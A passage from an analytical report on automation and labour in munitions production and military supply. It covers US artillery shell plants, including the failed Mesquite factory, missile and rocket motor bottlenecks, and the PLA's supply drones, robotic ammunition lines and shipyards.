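| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The plants made 10,000 more bodies than the Army finished. The finished total matches the output of the two Pennsylvania plants, so the Canadian bodies may still have been in transit or in storage. Filling lines may also have been running behind.

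Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general nevertheless called metal parts "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 rounds. That description fits the Army's plans, regardless of what happened in March. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), but without Mesquite it would have only 71,000 bodies to fill.

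Scranton's record is surprisingly poor. In 2020 the Army said a project there had raised the capacity of the 155-millimeter line from 12,000 to 15,000 shells a month. Six years later, partway through a $400 million modernization, Scranton was still making 15,000. The inspector general blamed problems upgrading the equipment. ABC News' *Pennsylvania ammo plant boosts production of key artillery shell* reported in August 2024 that Scranton and Wilkes-Barre together had gone from 24,000 to 36,000, and they were still at 36,000 in March 2026.

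The Army expected the three working plants to reach 71,000 shell bodies a month by September 2026, according to Vandiver (2026). Scranton would have had to more than double its output in six months for the plants to reach that rate. There seems to be no public data on whether it did.

### Mesquite, the automated plant that made no shells

The Army had expected almost a third of its shell bodies to come from the new plant in Mesquite, near Dallas, which General Dynamics owns and runs. The plant opened on May 29, 2024. According to the U.S. Army's *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility* (2024), it would be highly automated and able to change quickly between sizes from 60 to 155 millimeters. By March 2026 the plant had not made one body that met the contract's specifications.

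Repkon, a Turkish company, supplied the production lines. Its process adds a step called flow-forming, in which a machine spins the steel quickly while squeezing and rolling it into shape. The lines were available at once, whereas General Dynamics would have had to buy traditional equipment piece by piece. But Repkon had designed them for an older shell, the M107, and the Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier and uses different steel.

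ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), based on interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company and the government, reports that there was little checking. Repkon would not let the Americans visit factories already using its lines, and the Army signed without requiring anyone to show that the process could make an M795. General Dynamics had proposed one line, but the Army ordered three.

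Former workers told ProPublica what happened when the machines arrived:

- Robot arms became soaked in oil and caught fire while moving steel heated to 1,800 degrees. They also swung into other machines and dropped pieces of steel.
- The flow-forming machine often cracked the steel.
- Workers had to hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going, and the presses still misshaped nearly every shell.
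- Conveyor belts broke down and automated carts got lost.

General Dynamics says this account "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances," but did not respond when ProPublica asked which parts were wrong. Much of the detail relies on former workers' memories, though ProPublica also reviewed photographs, videos and internal documents. The inspector general separately found that the plant had produced nothing usable, so that central fact does not depend on the workers' memories.

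Scranton has used a robot in its forge since at least 2010, so Mesquite does not prove that robots are bad at making shells. The larger mistake was to order an unproven process that had never been used to make that shell. Automation may still have made things worse, because a robot set up for parts of a certain shape can easily drop or hit one that a press has deformed, while a person can adjust their grip.

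Mesquite also had enough workers. So few shells passed inspection that many employees had nothing to do. Supervisors restricted phones, so people brought crossword books. Managers then banned the crosswords and took away chairs after some workers fell asleep. Neither the Army nor General Dynamics seems to have said how many people the plant employed. The company has since furloughed or laid off most of the workers.

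The former workers also say that Repkon refused to share passwords for important equipment, and that machines sometimes moved because somebody in Turkey was operating them. Alarmed, the Texans tore out hardware to cut the connection. The Army says it has no evidence of sabotage or spying, and a supplier may need remote access to repair its equipment. But if an outsider did take control of an automated factory, the people inside might be the only ones who could notice and disconnect the machines. A plant with no staff would lack that protection, even if it could make shells without them.

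In August 2025 the Army ordered work to stop on two of the three lines. It lifted the order on April 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). By then the Army had spent $469 million, according to the inspector general. The Army later gave ProPublica a figure of $533 million.

General Dynamics is now investing $200 million of its own and replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like Scranton's. It expects to start production in 2027, and the Army plans for two lines that together make 20,000 bodies a month. The Army hopes to get another 9,000 a month from other suppliers by December 2028. With the 71,000 from the other three plants, the total would reach 100,000 a month, more than three years late. The inspector general was not convinced, because the Army did not explain how a plant that had made nothing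 would reach its new target.

GD–OTS has also hired Deterrence, a three-year-old firm that had never had a Pentagon contract, to add AI to its ammunition plants. Cushman, in *GD–OTS teams with Deterrence to bring AI to manufacturing facilities*, reports that the work covers plant efficiency, automation and connecting equipment. AI might warn operators that a press was drifting out of line before it ruined a batch, but someone would still have to realign it.

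### Newer filling plants

Automation has gone better in load, assemble and pack work. General Dynamics opened a filling plant in Camden, Arkansas, on April 22, 2025, two years after construction began. Its two lines should eventually fill 50,000 shells a month. Urbaniak quotes Ryan Oliver, an Army contracting officer who toured the plant, as saying that machines ran every process "with very few operators." The company had never filled this kind of shell and chose automation partly to get started quickly.

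Day & Zimmermann opened a smaller plant in Parsons, Kansas, in April 2026. According to *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* (Chambers, 2026), the plant will fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity and uses "enhanced automation." Neither Army article gives the number of employees or the number of shells filled so far. A tour for the official who managed the contract is also weak evidence of how a plant runs on an ordinary night.

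The Army spent much less on Camden and Parsons than on Mesquite. Its contract for Camden was worth $44.9 million, or about $900 for each shell of monthly capacity. It put $36 million into Parsons, or $3,000 per shell, and $469 million into Mesquite, or about $15,600 for each body the plant was supposed to make per month. The companies may have added money, so these figures may not be the full costs, but they may help explain why filling capacity could grow faster than the supply of bodies.

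The Army is also paying $635 million for a new complex at the Iowa plant. Chambers (2025) reports in *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* that the Army gave MSM Group North America the contract without competition and let work begin before settling the final terms. The Army had used the same fast method at Mesquite.

The German arms maker Rheinmetall opened a shell plant at Unterlüß, in Lower Saxony, in August 2025. It plans to make 350,000 shells a year there from 2027 with about 500 employees. Camden's two lines could fill more, at 600,000 a year, but Unterlüß has a published staffing figure, so its expected output per worker can be compared with Scranton's.

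### Shells per worker

In 2023 Scranton made more than 11,000 shells a month with about 300 people, according to Stars and Stripes. Assuming that each person works 160 hours a month, the comparison looks like this:

| | Scranton, 2023 | Unterlüß, planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Shells per month | 11,000 | 29,200 |
| People | 300 | 500 |
| Shells per person per month | 37 | 58 |
| Hours of labor per shell | 4.4 | 2.7 |

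Unterlüß would make almost 60 percent more shells per worker than Scranton. The real difference could be larger, because Rheinmetall plans to do more at Unterlüß than metalworking, though Scranton's employees also made mortar bodies. But this compares Scranton's actual output with Rheinmetall's planned output. In 2024, the same calculation using Mesquite's planned output would have looked excellent.

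Camden probably has much higher output per worker, but it handles only one stage of production. If it had 100 employees (an invented number), each would fill 500 shells a month, at about 20 minutes of labor per shell. If each shell also took 4.4 hours of metalwork at Scranton, the total would be about 4.7 hours, and replacing every person at Camden would save only about 7 percent of that labor.

At Scranton's 2023 rate, the Army would need about 2,700 people to make 100,000 shell bodies a month. That figure excludes the people who make steel and explosives, drive the trucks and repair the machines. The United States would still depend completely on a group small enough to raise Cotra's worry about coercion.

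### What held output back

Machinery that did not work or took too long to install has been the main limit on shell body production since 2024. Later stages of production have other limits.

One constraint is the supply of explosives. An M795 shell holds about 24 pounds of explosive, so making 100,000 shells a month would require about 1,200 tons a month. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has relied on imports. The Army has given a company that began as Repkon's American offshoot $435 million to build a TNT plant. The company, now called Paligen Technologies, told ProPublica that it and Repkon are wholly separate.

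A gun crew loads a separate propellant charge behind each shell to fire it, and the counts of shell bodies and filled rounds do not include these charges. One Army plant, in Radford, Virginia, is the main American source of the nitrocellulose in military propellant. A stoppage there could eventually leave the Army without enough propellant to fire its shells.

Money and orders have not been the main problem. The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155-millimeter production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver. But GAO found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overarching plan connecting munitions production and funding with what the military needs (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

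Russia is the clearest case of a country raising output mainly with more labor. In March 2024 a NATO official estimated that it was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, in factories that ran around the clock on 12-hour shifts. Its defense industry employed about 3.5 million people, up from between 2 and 2.5 million before the war. Russia had the advantage of having kept large Soviet-era plants, whose machines could produce more once there were workers to run them. Some estimates of its output also include refurbished old shells.

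The increase from 24,000 to 36,000 shell bodies in Pennsylvania may also have come partly from hiring and extra shifts, but the published accounts do not separate their effect from that of new equipment. If a plant has idle machines, adding a night shift may be the fastest way to produce more shells. At Mesquite, by contrast, workers were available but lacked working machines.

### Missiles and rocket motors

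Missiles depend much more on skilled manual work. One example is the Stinger, which one soldier can carry and fire at a helicopter or low-flying plane. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025) explains that workers assemble it by hand, and that by 2022 most of those with the right skills had retired. The United States had not bought a Stinger in 18 years. Some seeker parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. The Army ordered replacements in May 2022 but did not expect any until at least mid-2026.

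Raytheon, which makes the Stinger, brought back retired employees in their 70s to teach new ones how to build it. This supports Lee's argument that workers know things that nobody has written down. It also partly supports Cotra's reply, because the knowledge could be recovered, though people had to teach it.

Loidolt compares four missiles and finds that prewar orders best explain which ones the industry could make faster. Production of an advanced Patriot interceptor doubled between 2022 and 2024, while production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14 percent. The Patriot line had already been busy, while the Javelin line had barely been running. The sample is small and was not chosen at random, but it suggests that steady orders, which keep workers employed and suppliers in business, can matter more than the product's complexity.

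Automation can't help much with some missiles, because so few are built that a robot doing one job on each would be idle for most of the year. Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the Navy's new hypersonic missiles a year, about half the target of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). GAO blamed the shortfall on contaminated parts, incomplete kits, workforce gaps and the complexity of the design.

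Rocket motors are a more promising target because nearly every American missile needs one. Workers fill a case with a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidizer, let it harden and inspect it for cracks. The work involves explosives, so plants have the same safety reason to keep people at a distance. But only two American companies were making these motors by 2017, down from six in 1995, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Several others have since announced plans to enter the business. General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin broke ground in Arkansas on a plant that should make thousands of motors starting in 2028, according to Defense Daily's *GD And Lockheed Martin Break Ground On New SRM Facility*.

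The war with Iran has made the shortage more urgent because it used up more interceptors after the Pentagon had set its production targets for them. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that problems with motors, their ingredients, inspection or the specialized workforce could delay several missiles at once, according to ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. Companies that make missiles and motors paid for the study and would benefit from more orders, but Loidolt also identifies motors as a limit on Stinger and Javelin production.

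A former Army official told ProPublica that ordinary ammunition was again a low priority and "everything now is about interceptors, missiles." The war has therefore shifted the Pentagon's attention from ammunition, which machines can make in bulk, to weapons that still need scarce, skilled workers.

Workers who make missile motors could have considerable leverage in a long war. According to Loidolt, public war games suggest that the United States could run out of munitions within weeks of the start of a conflict with China. If missiles ran out that quickly, a walkout by these workers would affect the war much sooner than one at a shipyard.

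## Doctrine, exercises and state media: automation of Chinese military supply

The outcome of a war with China would also depend on how well China could supply its own forces. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has publicly tested supply drones since 2018, and its officers write about a supply system in which AI does much of the planning. No outside auditor checks these efforts the way GAO checks American submarine spending. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese state media, military journals and the foreign analysts who read them.

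### What "intelligentized" means

Chinese officers use *zhinenghua*, usually translated as "intelligentized," to describe forces and support built around AI and unmanned systems. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, includes logistics in its definition of the term, along with command and the steps between finding a target and hitting it. Xi Jinping made intelligentization a major priority in 2020. That year *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA doctrinal text, called it a "new military revolution."

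An older term, "informationized," describes forces that share networks and databases. A depot that records every crate electronically is informationized. An intelligentized depot would also predict which crates a brigade will need next week and arrange to send them.

For supply, the idea covers four steps. Most of these examples come from Defense One's *Inside China's nascent, AI-powered military logistics system*:

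1. *Sensing stocks and needs.* Each item gets its own code, and sensors in fuel tanks report levels continuously instead of at periodic checks.
2. *Predicting demand.* Software compares stocks with past use and warns when something is running low.
3. *Assigning loads.* Units in Tibet order supplies through an app called Xueyu. A central platform combines the orders and helps planners share out trucks, aircraft and warehouse space.
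4. *Delivering.* Drones or the Mule-200, a tracked robot, carry loads over the last stretch.

Only the fourth step moves anything. The others are clerical and planning work.

PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, described a drill in which software located spare parts in a warehouse, but a sergeant still ran the warehouse and soldiers still did the lifting and driving. According to a summary by the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research center, a brigade of the 82nd Group Army needed parts, so Sergeant Zhang Meng typed at a keyboard and a screen showed where they were. Soldiers from a repair unit then loaded the parts and drove them to the damaged equipment. The newspaper compared the software to a "smart steward."

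The PLA has also saved labor by moving less equipment. Units used to take tents, generators and office equipment with them on every rotation, but some bases now lend these from a shared pool. By late 2024, prototype warehouses held more than 100,000 items and had made nearly 80,000 loans, according to Defense One.

### The Joint Logistics Support Force

The PLA created the Joint Logistics Support Force in September 2016. The force runs depots and support centers in each region. In *China's Logistic Support to Expeditionary Operations*, McCauley (2020) told a US congressional commission that it provides fuel, transport, medical care and other general support to all the services, while each service still handles items that only it uses.

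*Handling Logistics in a Reformed PLA* (Luce and Richter, 2019) explains that the reform separated management from delivery. The Logistics Support Department, which answers to the Central Military Commission at the top of the armed forces, writes the rules and manages resources, while the Joint Logistics Support Force delivers supplies. An order to make supply drones standard would therefore probably come from the department, even though the force appears in most of the videos.

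Merging organizations has probably removed far more people from Chinese military supply than drones have. Luce and Richter report that mergers had eliminated 94 rear depots, 47 hospitals and nearly 2,000 other support organizations by 2005. These and related cuts allowed the PLA to shrink by at least 135,000 troops. Part of that reduction came from civilian staff taking over soldiers' work.

Luce and Richter also describe corruption as a persistent problem in PLA logistics. This may be another reason to keep records automatically, since fuel is harder to steal from a tank whose sensor reports every change in level.

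### From courier drones to a 3.5-ton payload

In October 2017 the air force signed a five-year agreement with five delivery companies. Three months later it tried out drones from two of them, SF Express and JD. The fullest account is China Military Online's *Air Force uses civil UAVs in joint logistics support drill* (2018).

In Yunnan, in the southwest, an SF drone dropped six sets of radar repair equipment within 50 meters of the intended spot. The delivery took 60 minutes, about 90 minutes less than by truck. In Shaanxi, two small drones took 22 minutes to bring snakebite serum and other supplies to a radar station's basketball court in the mountains, a trip that would have taken a truck at least two hours. A medical officer unloaded the drones, which then flew back autonomously. The account omits who controlled the drones on the way out, how far they flew and how much their loads weighed.

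From 2020 the PLA held more of these drills in Tibet and other difficult terrain. *Sustaining China's Sovereignty Claims* (Tirk and Green, 2021) found that in nearly all the exercises up to then, drones took a small quantity of supplies to troops in a remote place. In one drill the navy used more than 20 drones to supply mountainous islands. In another, soldiers wore powered exoskeletons, frames that help them carry heavy loads. Janes' *PLA troops in Tibet deploying UAVs for logistics support* notes that the Tibet drones dropped their boxes without landing.

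Janes' *PLA airborne forces use UAVs for forward resupply* describes a more ambitious exercise from 2021. One drone brought ammunition to troops pinned down by enemy fire, and another flew low in search of casualties while an operator watched its video. Medics had to lift a wounded soldier aboard. Eight smaller drones then supplied scattered positions and coordinated their own flight.

The Joint Logistics Support Force brought together hundreds of arms makers for an equipment selection event in 2022. State television showed a drone carrying a "wounded soldier" on a stretcher and an uncrewed six-wheeled truck moving 80 tonnes of munitions, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military looks for new drones and intelligent vehicles for logistics*. That load would nearly meet the daily shell needs of the 18 howitzers in the earlier comparison. But the load alone would put an average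 of more than 13 tonnes on each wheel, so the truck would probably need strong roads and bridges. The report omits the distance travelled, who loaded the truck and whether the PLA bought any of this equipment.

*High tech equipment including exoskeleton, robot dog, drone-laser combination deployed* (Liu, 2025) describes a drill in which a regiment in Xinjiang tried a mixture of machines. When the regiment learned that the road ahead was damaged, soldiers unloaded the trucks and continued with drones and exoskeletons. A photograph showed a soldier walking beside a robot dog that carried two boxes. In *China performs attack training with robot dogs weapons in western plateau*, Jake Vartanian, an analyst at the US Army War College, says that one similar drone carries about 55 pounds for an hour and another carries 44 pounds for three hours.

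The largest aircraft are recent. Xinhua (2026) reported that the FP-985, a fixed-wing drone, flew yak dairy products from Tibet to Sichuan in January 2026. In November the state-owned arms maker Norinco announced an airdrop test of a bigger drone, the LUCA, according to Global Times' *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities* (2026).

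| Reported | Terrain | Load | Distance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2020, army | Tibetan Plateau, 4,500 m | Food and water; weight not given | Not given | Not given |
| Nov. 2020, army | Tibet | Food on nine drones | Not given | Not given |
| Dec. 2021, airborne troops | Not given | One drone able to carry 100 kg; eight smaller ones | More than 10 km for the eight | Operator for the casualty drone; the eight coordinated themselves |
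| Jan. 2025, army | Xinjiang plateau | Boxes and crates | Not given | Soldiers alongside the robot dog |
| Jan. 2026, FP-985 maker | Mountains, Tibet to Sichuan | Capacity over 2 tonnes | More than 1,100 km | Not given |
| Nov. 2026, Norinco | Not given | Capacity 3.5 tonnes | Not given; dropped from 300 m | Ground station monitored the flight |

One full LUCA flight could carry more than the two American K-MAX helicopters in Afghanistan moved between them on an average day. It would take about 24 such flights to bring the 18 howitzers a day's supply of shells. Norinco says crews can load or unload the aircraft and turn it around in as little as 15 minutes, but doesn't say how many people that takes.

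Norinco also says the LUCA can finish its mission without help from the ground if it loses its data link. The aircraft still needs certification before regular service.

Some units have used much simpler equipment. In *China repurposes commercial UAVs for military resupply missions*, Majumdar and Parakala identified one drone in an 83rd Group Army exercise as a crop sprayer sold online. Soldiers had added a makeshift compartment, which they filled with rifle ammunition through a hatch. An operator could fly the drone by remote control or set waypoints for it to follow.

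### What Chinese officers say drones are for

Chinese officers mostly describe supply drones as useful for reaching places that trucks cannot. The commander of the Xinjiang Military District wrote in 2018 that large drones could supply border posts when winter closed the mountain passes. A department head at the PLA's National Defense University added islands, special forces, and ground contaminated by radiation, chemicals or germs. Tirk and Green quote both from a Chinese military journal. Other accounts mention speed, enemy fire and the weight soldiers carry.

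The PLA could meet these goals and still use just as many people. If snow closes a pass, a drone may be the only way to deliver supplies, so using one adds work for its crew without taking any from a driver. Tirk and Green expected drones to help the PLA expand its presence along disputed borders with few extra logistical resources. In that case, the PLA might use the labor it saved to keep more soldiers at the front.

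The one clear statement about manpower came in 2017 from Zheng Xuexiang, the head of air force logistics. He said the air force's old supply network "with limited manpower can no longer meet growing demand," according to Xinhua's *Chinese air force signs commercial agreement with logistics companies*. His main solution was to hire delivery companies, and he mentioned drones only as something to explore. Hiring a courier replaces a soldier with a civilian, who can still stop the delivery. By 2021, JD said it was handling more than 60 percent of orders on the PLA's online procurement site, according to Defense One, so its warehouse workers, who aren't counted in military staffing figures, may also be able to hold up supplies.

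A 2017 law lets the government take over civilian vehicles and transport facilities for defense, even when companies are reluctant. McCauley reports that companies did not seem to be complying fully with the law and that PLA writers considered it inadequate.

New rules for field kitchens may also make it much easier for the PLA to replace a cook, though it still needs cooks. *From Kitchen to Combat Power* (Arostegui, 2026) describes manuals that standardize 136 regional dishes, giving ingredients to the gram and cutting sizes to the centimeter, so that the result no longer depends on the cook's ability. In drills, drones and ground robots have carried such meals to trenches.

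A general shortage of soldiers is less likely to explain supply drones in China than in Ukraine, because China has about two million active troops and is not fighting a war. Commanders may still want fewer people in certain places, since skilled specialists are harder to find and a soldier at 4,500 meters is expensive to support. The case that labor shortages motivate automation is much stronger for factories.

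### Ammunition plants

Xu Zhigang, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a reporter around the start of 2018 that about a quarter of China's ammunition factories had replaced many workers with machines or begun to do so. The claim rests on one press report, South China Morning Post's *Why China's ammunition factories are being turned over to robots*, which also describes a bomb assembly line that had gone from more than 100 workers to three. One person supervised from a blast shelter, and the other two did tasks the robots could not manage, such as joining thin, loose wires in the bombs.

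Xu said the robots' arms ran on compressed air because static electricity from electric motors could start a fire. He thought the upgrade could double or triple the country's ammunition output within a decade. Each robot did the work of five people, but supplies of raw materials would limit the gain.

Xu was a lead scientist in the program and had reason to be proud of it. The Academy's bulletin carried an article on the same subject, *Technology Development and Application of Intelligent Process Equipment and Predictive Control System* (2018), whose full title refers to safety in ammunition production. The article makes the program's existence more credible, but the figures seem to have no independent confirmation.

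If the description is accurate, labor on the bomb line had fallen by 97 percent, but those bombs still needed the two workers who connected the wires. The figure of three workers leaves out whoever repairs the robots and brings in the explosives.

Xu gave safety and a lack of workers as the reasons for using robots. He said young people would not work in an ammunition plant however much it paid. Many of these plants are in mountains or deserts, and some workers still assembled dangerous parts by hand.

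Shivanand (2022), in *DSA 2022*, reports a similar claim by an official of Poly Defence, a state-owned arms company. The official said at a trade show that a new line could make 8,000 hand grenades in an eight-hour shift with no more than 15 people, down from 60. That is at most 54 seconds of labor per grenade. The official did not say how many grenades the 60 workers had made, so the full gain in productivity is unknown.

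Makers of mining explosives, a civilian product, are unusually direct about wanting fewer workers. Gong, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *重铵油炸药连续化生产线的研究与应用*, describe a production line for one such explosive that needs at most five operators. They criticize older lines for using too many and say the industry is moving toward fewer. *Structural Design and Analysis of the Special Robot for Projectile Tail Wing* describes a robot for a single manual job, feeding shell bodies into a machine that tightens their parts. A plant that needs such a robot is probably still some way from full automation.

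A human chokepoint may also be a weaker check in China than in the United States. Every legal Chinese union belongs to a federation that the Communist Party controls, and China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Workers still strike, but those at a remote state arms plant would have little protection if they refused to work.

### Shipyards that build for both markets

Chinese yards completed 56.1 percent of the world's shipbuilding in 2025 and won 69 percent of new orders, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Hudong-Zhonghua sees high-end shipbuilding as growth anchor* (2026). Hudong-Zhonghua specializes in liquefied gas carriers and very large container ships. It is also one of China's main naval yards and has built amphibious assault ships and frigates, according to Janes' *Hudong-Zhonghua shipyard to relocate to Changxing Island near Shanghai*. Robots bought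 to build merchant ships could therefore also be used to build warships, but public accounts seldom cover this.

PortNews, citing company figures, reports that robots on a flat steel panel line at Wuhu Shipyard raised monthly output from about 200 panels to 253 while the number of workers fell from 35 to 20, so output per worker more than doubled. The remaining workers mostly do final repairs and grinding. This report is the only source for the claim, and flat panels are the easiest part of a ship to automate.

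Chinese engineers face the same difficulty as American yards in using robots to weld a ship's varied parts. Liu, Zheng and Huang write in *Artificial intelligence enhanced smart welding islands* that most industrial welding robots cannot adapt to this variety. In June 2026 a Chinese offshore oil company put a more flexible system into service to weld parts for oil and gas platforms, after nearly ten months of adjustments and checks on site, according to Global Times' *China's first self-developed marine welding robot system enters service* (2026). Automated design is at an earlier stage. An engineer at China State Shipbuilding Corporation, the world's largest shipbuilder, said that preparing the company's data for AI was "fraught with difficulties," according to China Daily's *Largest shipbuilder exploring automated design* (2026).

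Chinese shipyards seem to be short of workers. *Chinese robotics is quietly cornering a new niche. How will shipyards benefit?* (Ma, 2026) cites an aging workforce and safety as reasons for using climbing robots in maintenance. China as a whole lacks nearly 3.5 million welders, according to Xinhua's *AI capability boost strengthens China's advanced manufacturing base* (2025). If each robot replaces 2.5 welders, filling the gap would take about 1.4 million robots, and the factory Xinhua visited makes 1,000 a year. Xinhua does not explain how the shortage was estimated, and robot makers benefit from a high estimate.

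China's labor shortage therefore looks more like the American one than the difference in population suggests. Both countries have trouble finding people for hot, dangerous industrial jobs. But China has a far larger shipbuilding workforce, so it can add robots without first rebuilding an industry.

### How much the sources can show

Strategic Studies Institute's *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* explains that one of the core functions of the newspaper PLA Daily is to present exemplary units for others to copy. A story about one brigade's smart warehouse is therefore decent evidence that leaders want more of them. It also suggests that most brigades do not have one yet.

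State television has no reason to broadcast failures such as drone crashes, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to omit them. Journal articles are often more open about problems, but many are about plans. For example, *Overview of the Development of Intelligent Unmanned Support Equipment* (Yue and Gao, 2024) covers existing problems alongside needs and future trends.

Foreign analysts also have interests, since an American military institute that studies the PLA is easier to justify if the PLA is formidable. But these incentives do not determine the conclusion. Tirk and Green, who work for a defense contractor's research center, called the PLA's goals for supply drones "largely aspirational."

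Purchasing documents would be better evidence than exercise videos, because a military has less reason to stage them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, but it covers command, surveillance and targeting. A similar study of supply would be useful if it included the number of machines ordered and delivered.

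### Is China ahead?

China has more than half of the world's installed industrial robots, according to Xinhua, and its companies dominate the market for small drones. A PLA unit can buy a crop sprayer online and convert it into a supply drone, while the American military is still trying to remove Chinese parts from its own drones. The LUCA can carry far more than the small cargo drones American forces have bought. The PLA can also draw on delivery companies that already move huge numbers of parcels. If China made a serious effort to automate supply, it could probably build the machines faster than any other country.

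The PLA's record so far is less impressive. Ukraine has recorded more than 30,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in one month, while the PLA has published no comparable total. In October 2026, China Military Online's *PLA Joint Logistic Support Force Conducts Comprehensive Field Training* (2026) called unmanned equipment a highlight but gave no numbers. China Military Online's *Joint Logistic Support Brigade in Combat-oriented Assessment* (2026) shows soldiers in one of the force's brigades still practicing fuel supply, loading and unloading, and ammunition distribution three months earlier.

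Tirk and Green proposed five signs that supply drones were becoming a normal part of the PLA. The public evidence by November 2026 is mixed:

| Sign proposed in 2021 | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Leaders say drones have sped up operations or made border units more effective | No clear example |
| The PLA adopts technical standards for supply drones | No clear example |
| The Logistics Support Department issues guidance on using them | Guidance on field meals, which drones have carried in drills |
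| Units combine them with AI and networked sensors | Tests of the separate parts; little sign of a complete system |
| The Joint Logistics Support Force uses them in large joint exercises | Yes, in training with other services, but without figures |

Secret standards or orders could exist, so the blanks are weak evidence of absence. The last row does show progress since 2021.

Most major Chinese exercises also assume reliable communications and access to civilian support, according to The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026). In a war, jamming could stop the drones, and false data could send supplies to the wrong place. The software has learned from peacetime consumption, so it may predict wartime needs poorly. The Strategist adds that China has not fought a war since 1979 and that its officers need many approvals to change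 how they supply their forces. Chinese military writers do recognize the danger of relying on networks, and the PLA tests ways to cope with disruption.

China appears to have more capacity than the United States to make the machines, but there is no good evidence that it has removed more people from military supply. Both countries still rely on soldiers to load, drive and repair. Ukraine is well ahead of both in using supply robots routinely.

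### Do the two countries copy each other?

In the two-state game, each government automates because it does better that way whatever its rival does. Officials' public explanations are less tidy.

The PLA has long treated foreign forces as models. Luce and Richter write that Joint Vision 2020, an American plan for future warfare, inspired the PLA's joint logistics system, and McCauley reports that PLA theorists studied how the United States stores equipment abroad in advance. More recently, DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily presented Ukraine's Delta software as a model, arguing that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let its officers make more decisions. The Party might more readily trust software, which would follow rules set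 in Beijing.

A medical journal of China's armed police contains similar borrowing. Its article on unmanned equipment and battlefield medicine, *战争中应用智能化无人化装备对卫勤保障发展的影响* (2026), cites work on lessons from the war in Ukraine and an essay on great-power competition by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

Americans more often cite China as a threat. Hicks presented Replicator in 2023 as a way to overcome China's advantage in mass (more ships, missiles and people). In CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues argue that China's rapid prototyping should further motivate American leaders to reform how the Pentagon buys equipment. This argument directly uses one country's methods as a reason for change in the other, but it comes from researchers and concerns military AI in general.

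No senior Chinese or American official appears to have publicly cited the other country's supply robots as the reason for building their own. The Pentagon's main argument for its work on contested logistics is that an enemy would attack American supply lines. American commanders would want to keep their own drivers out of range of Chinese missiles and drones even if China promised to keep drivers in all its trucks.
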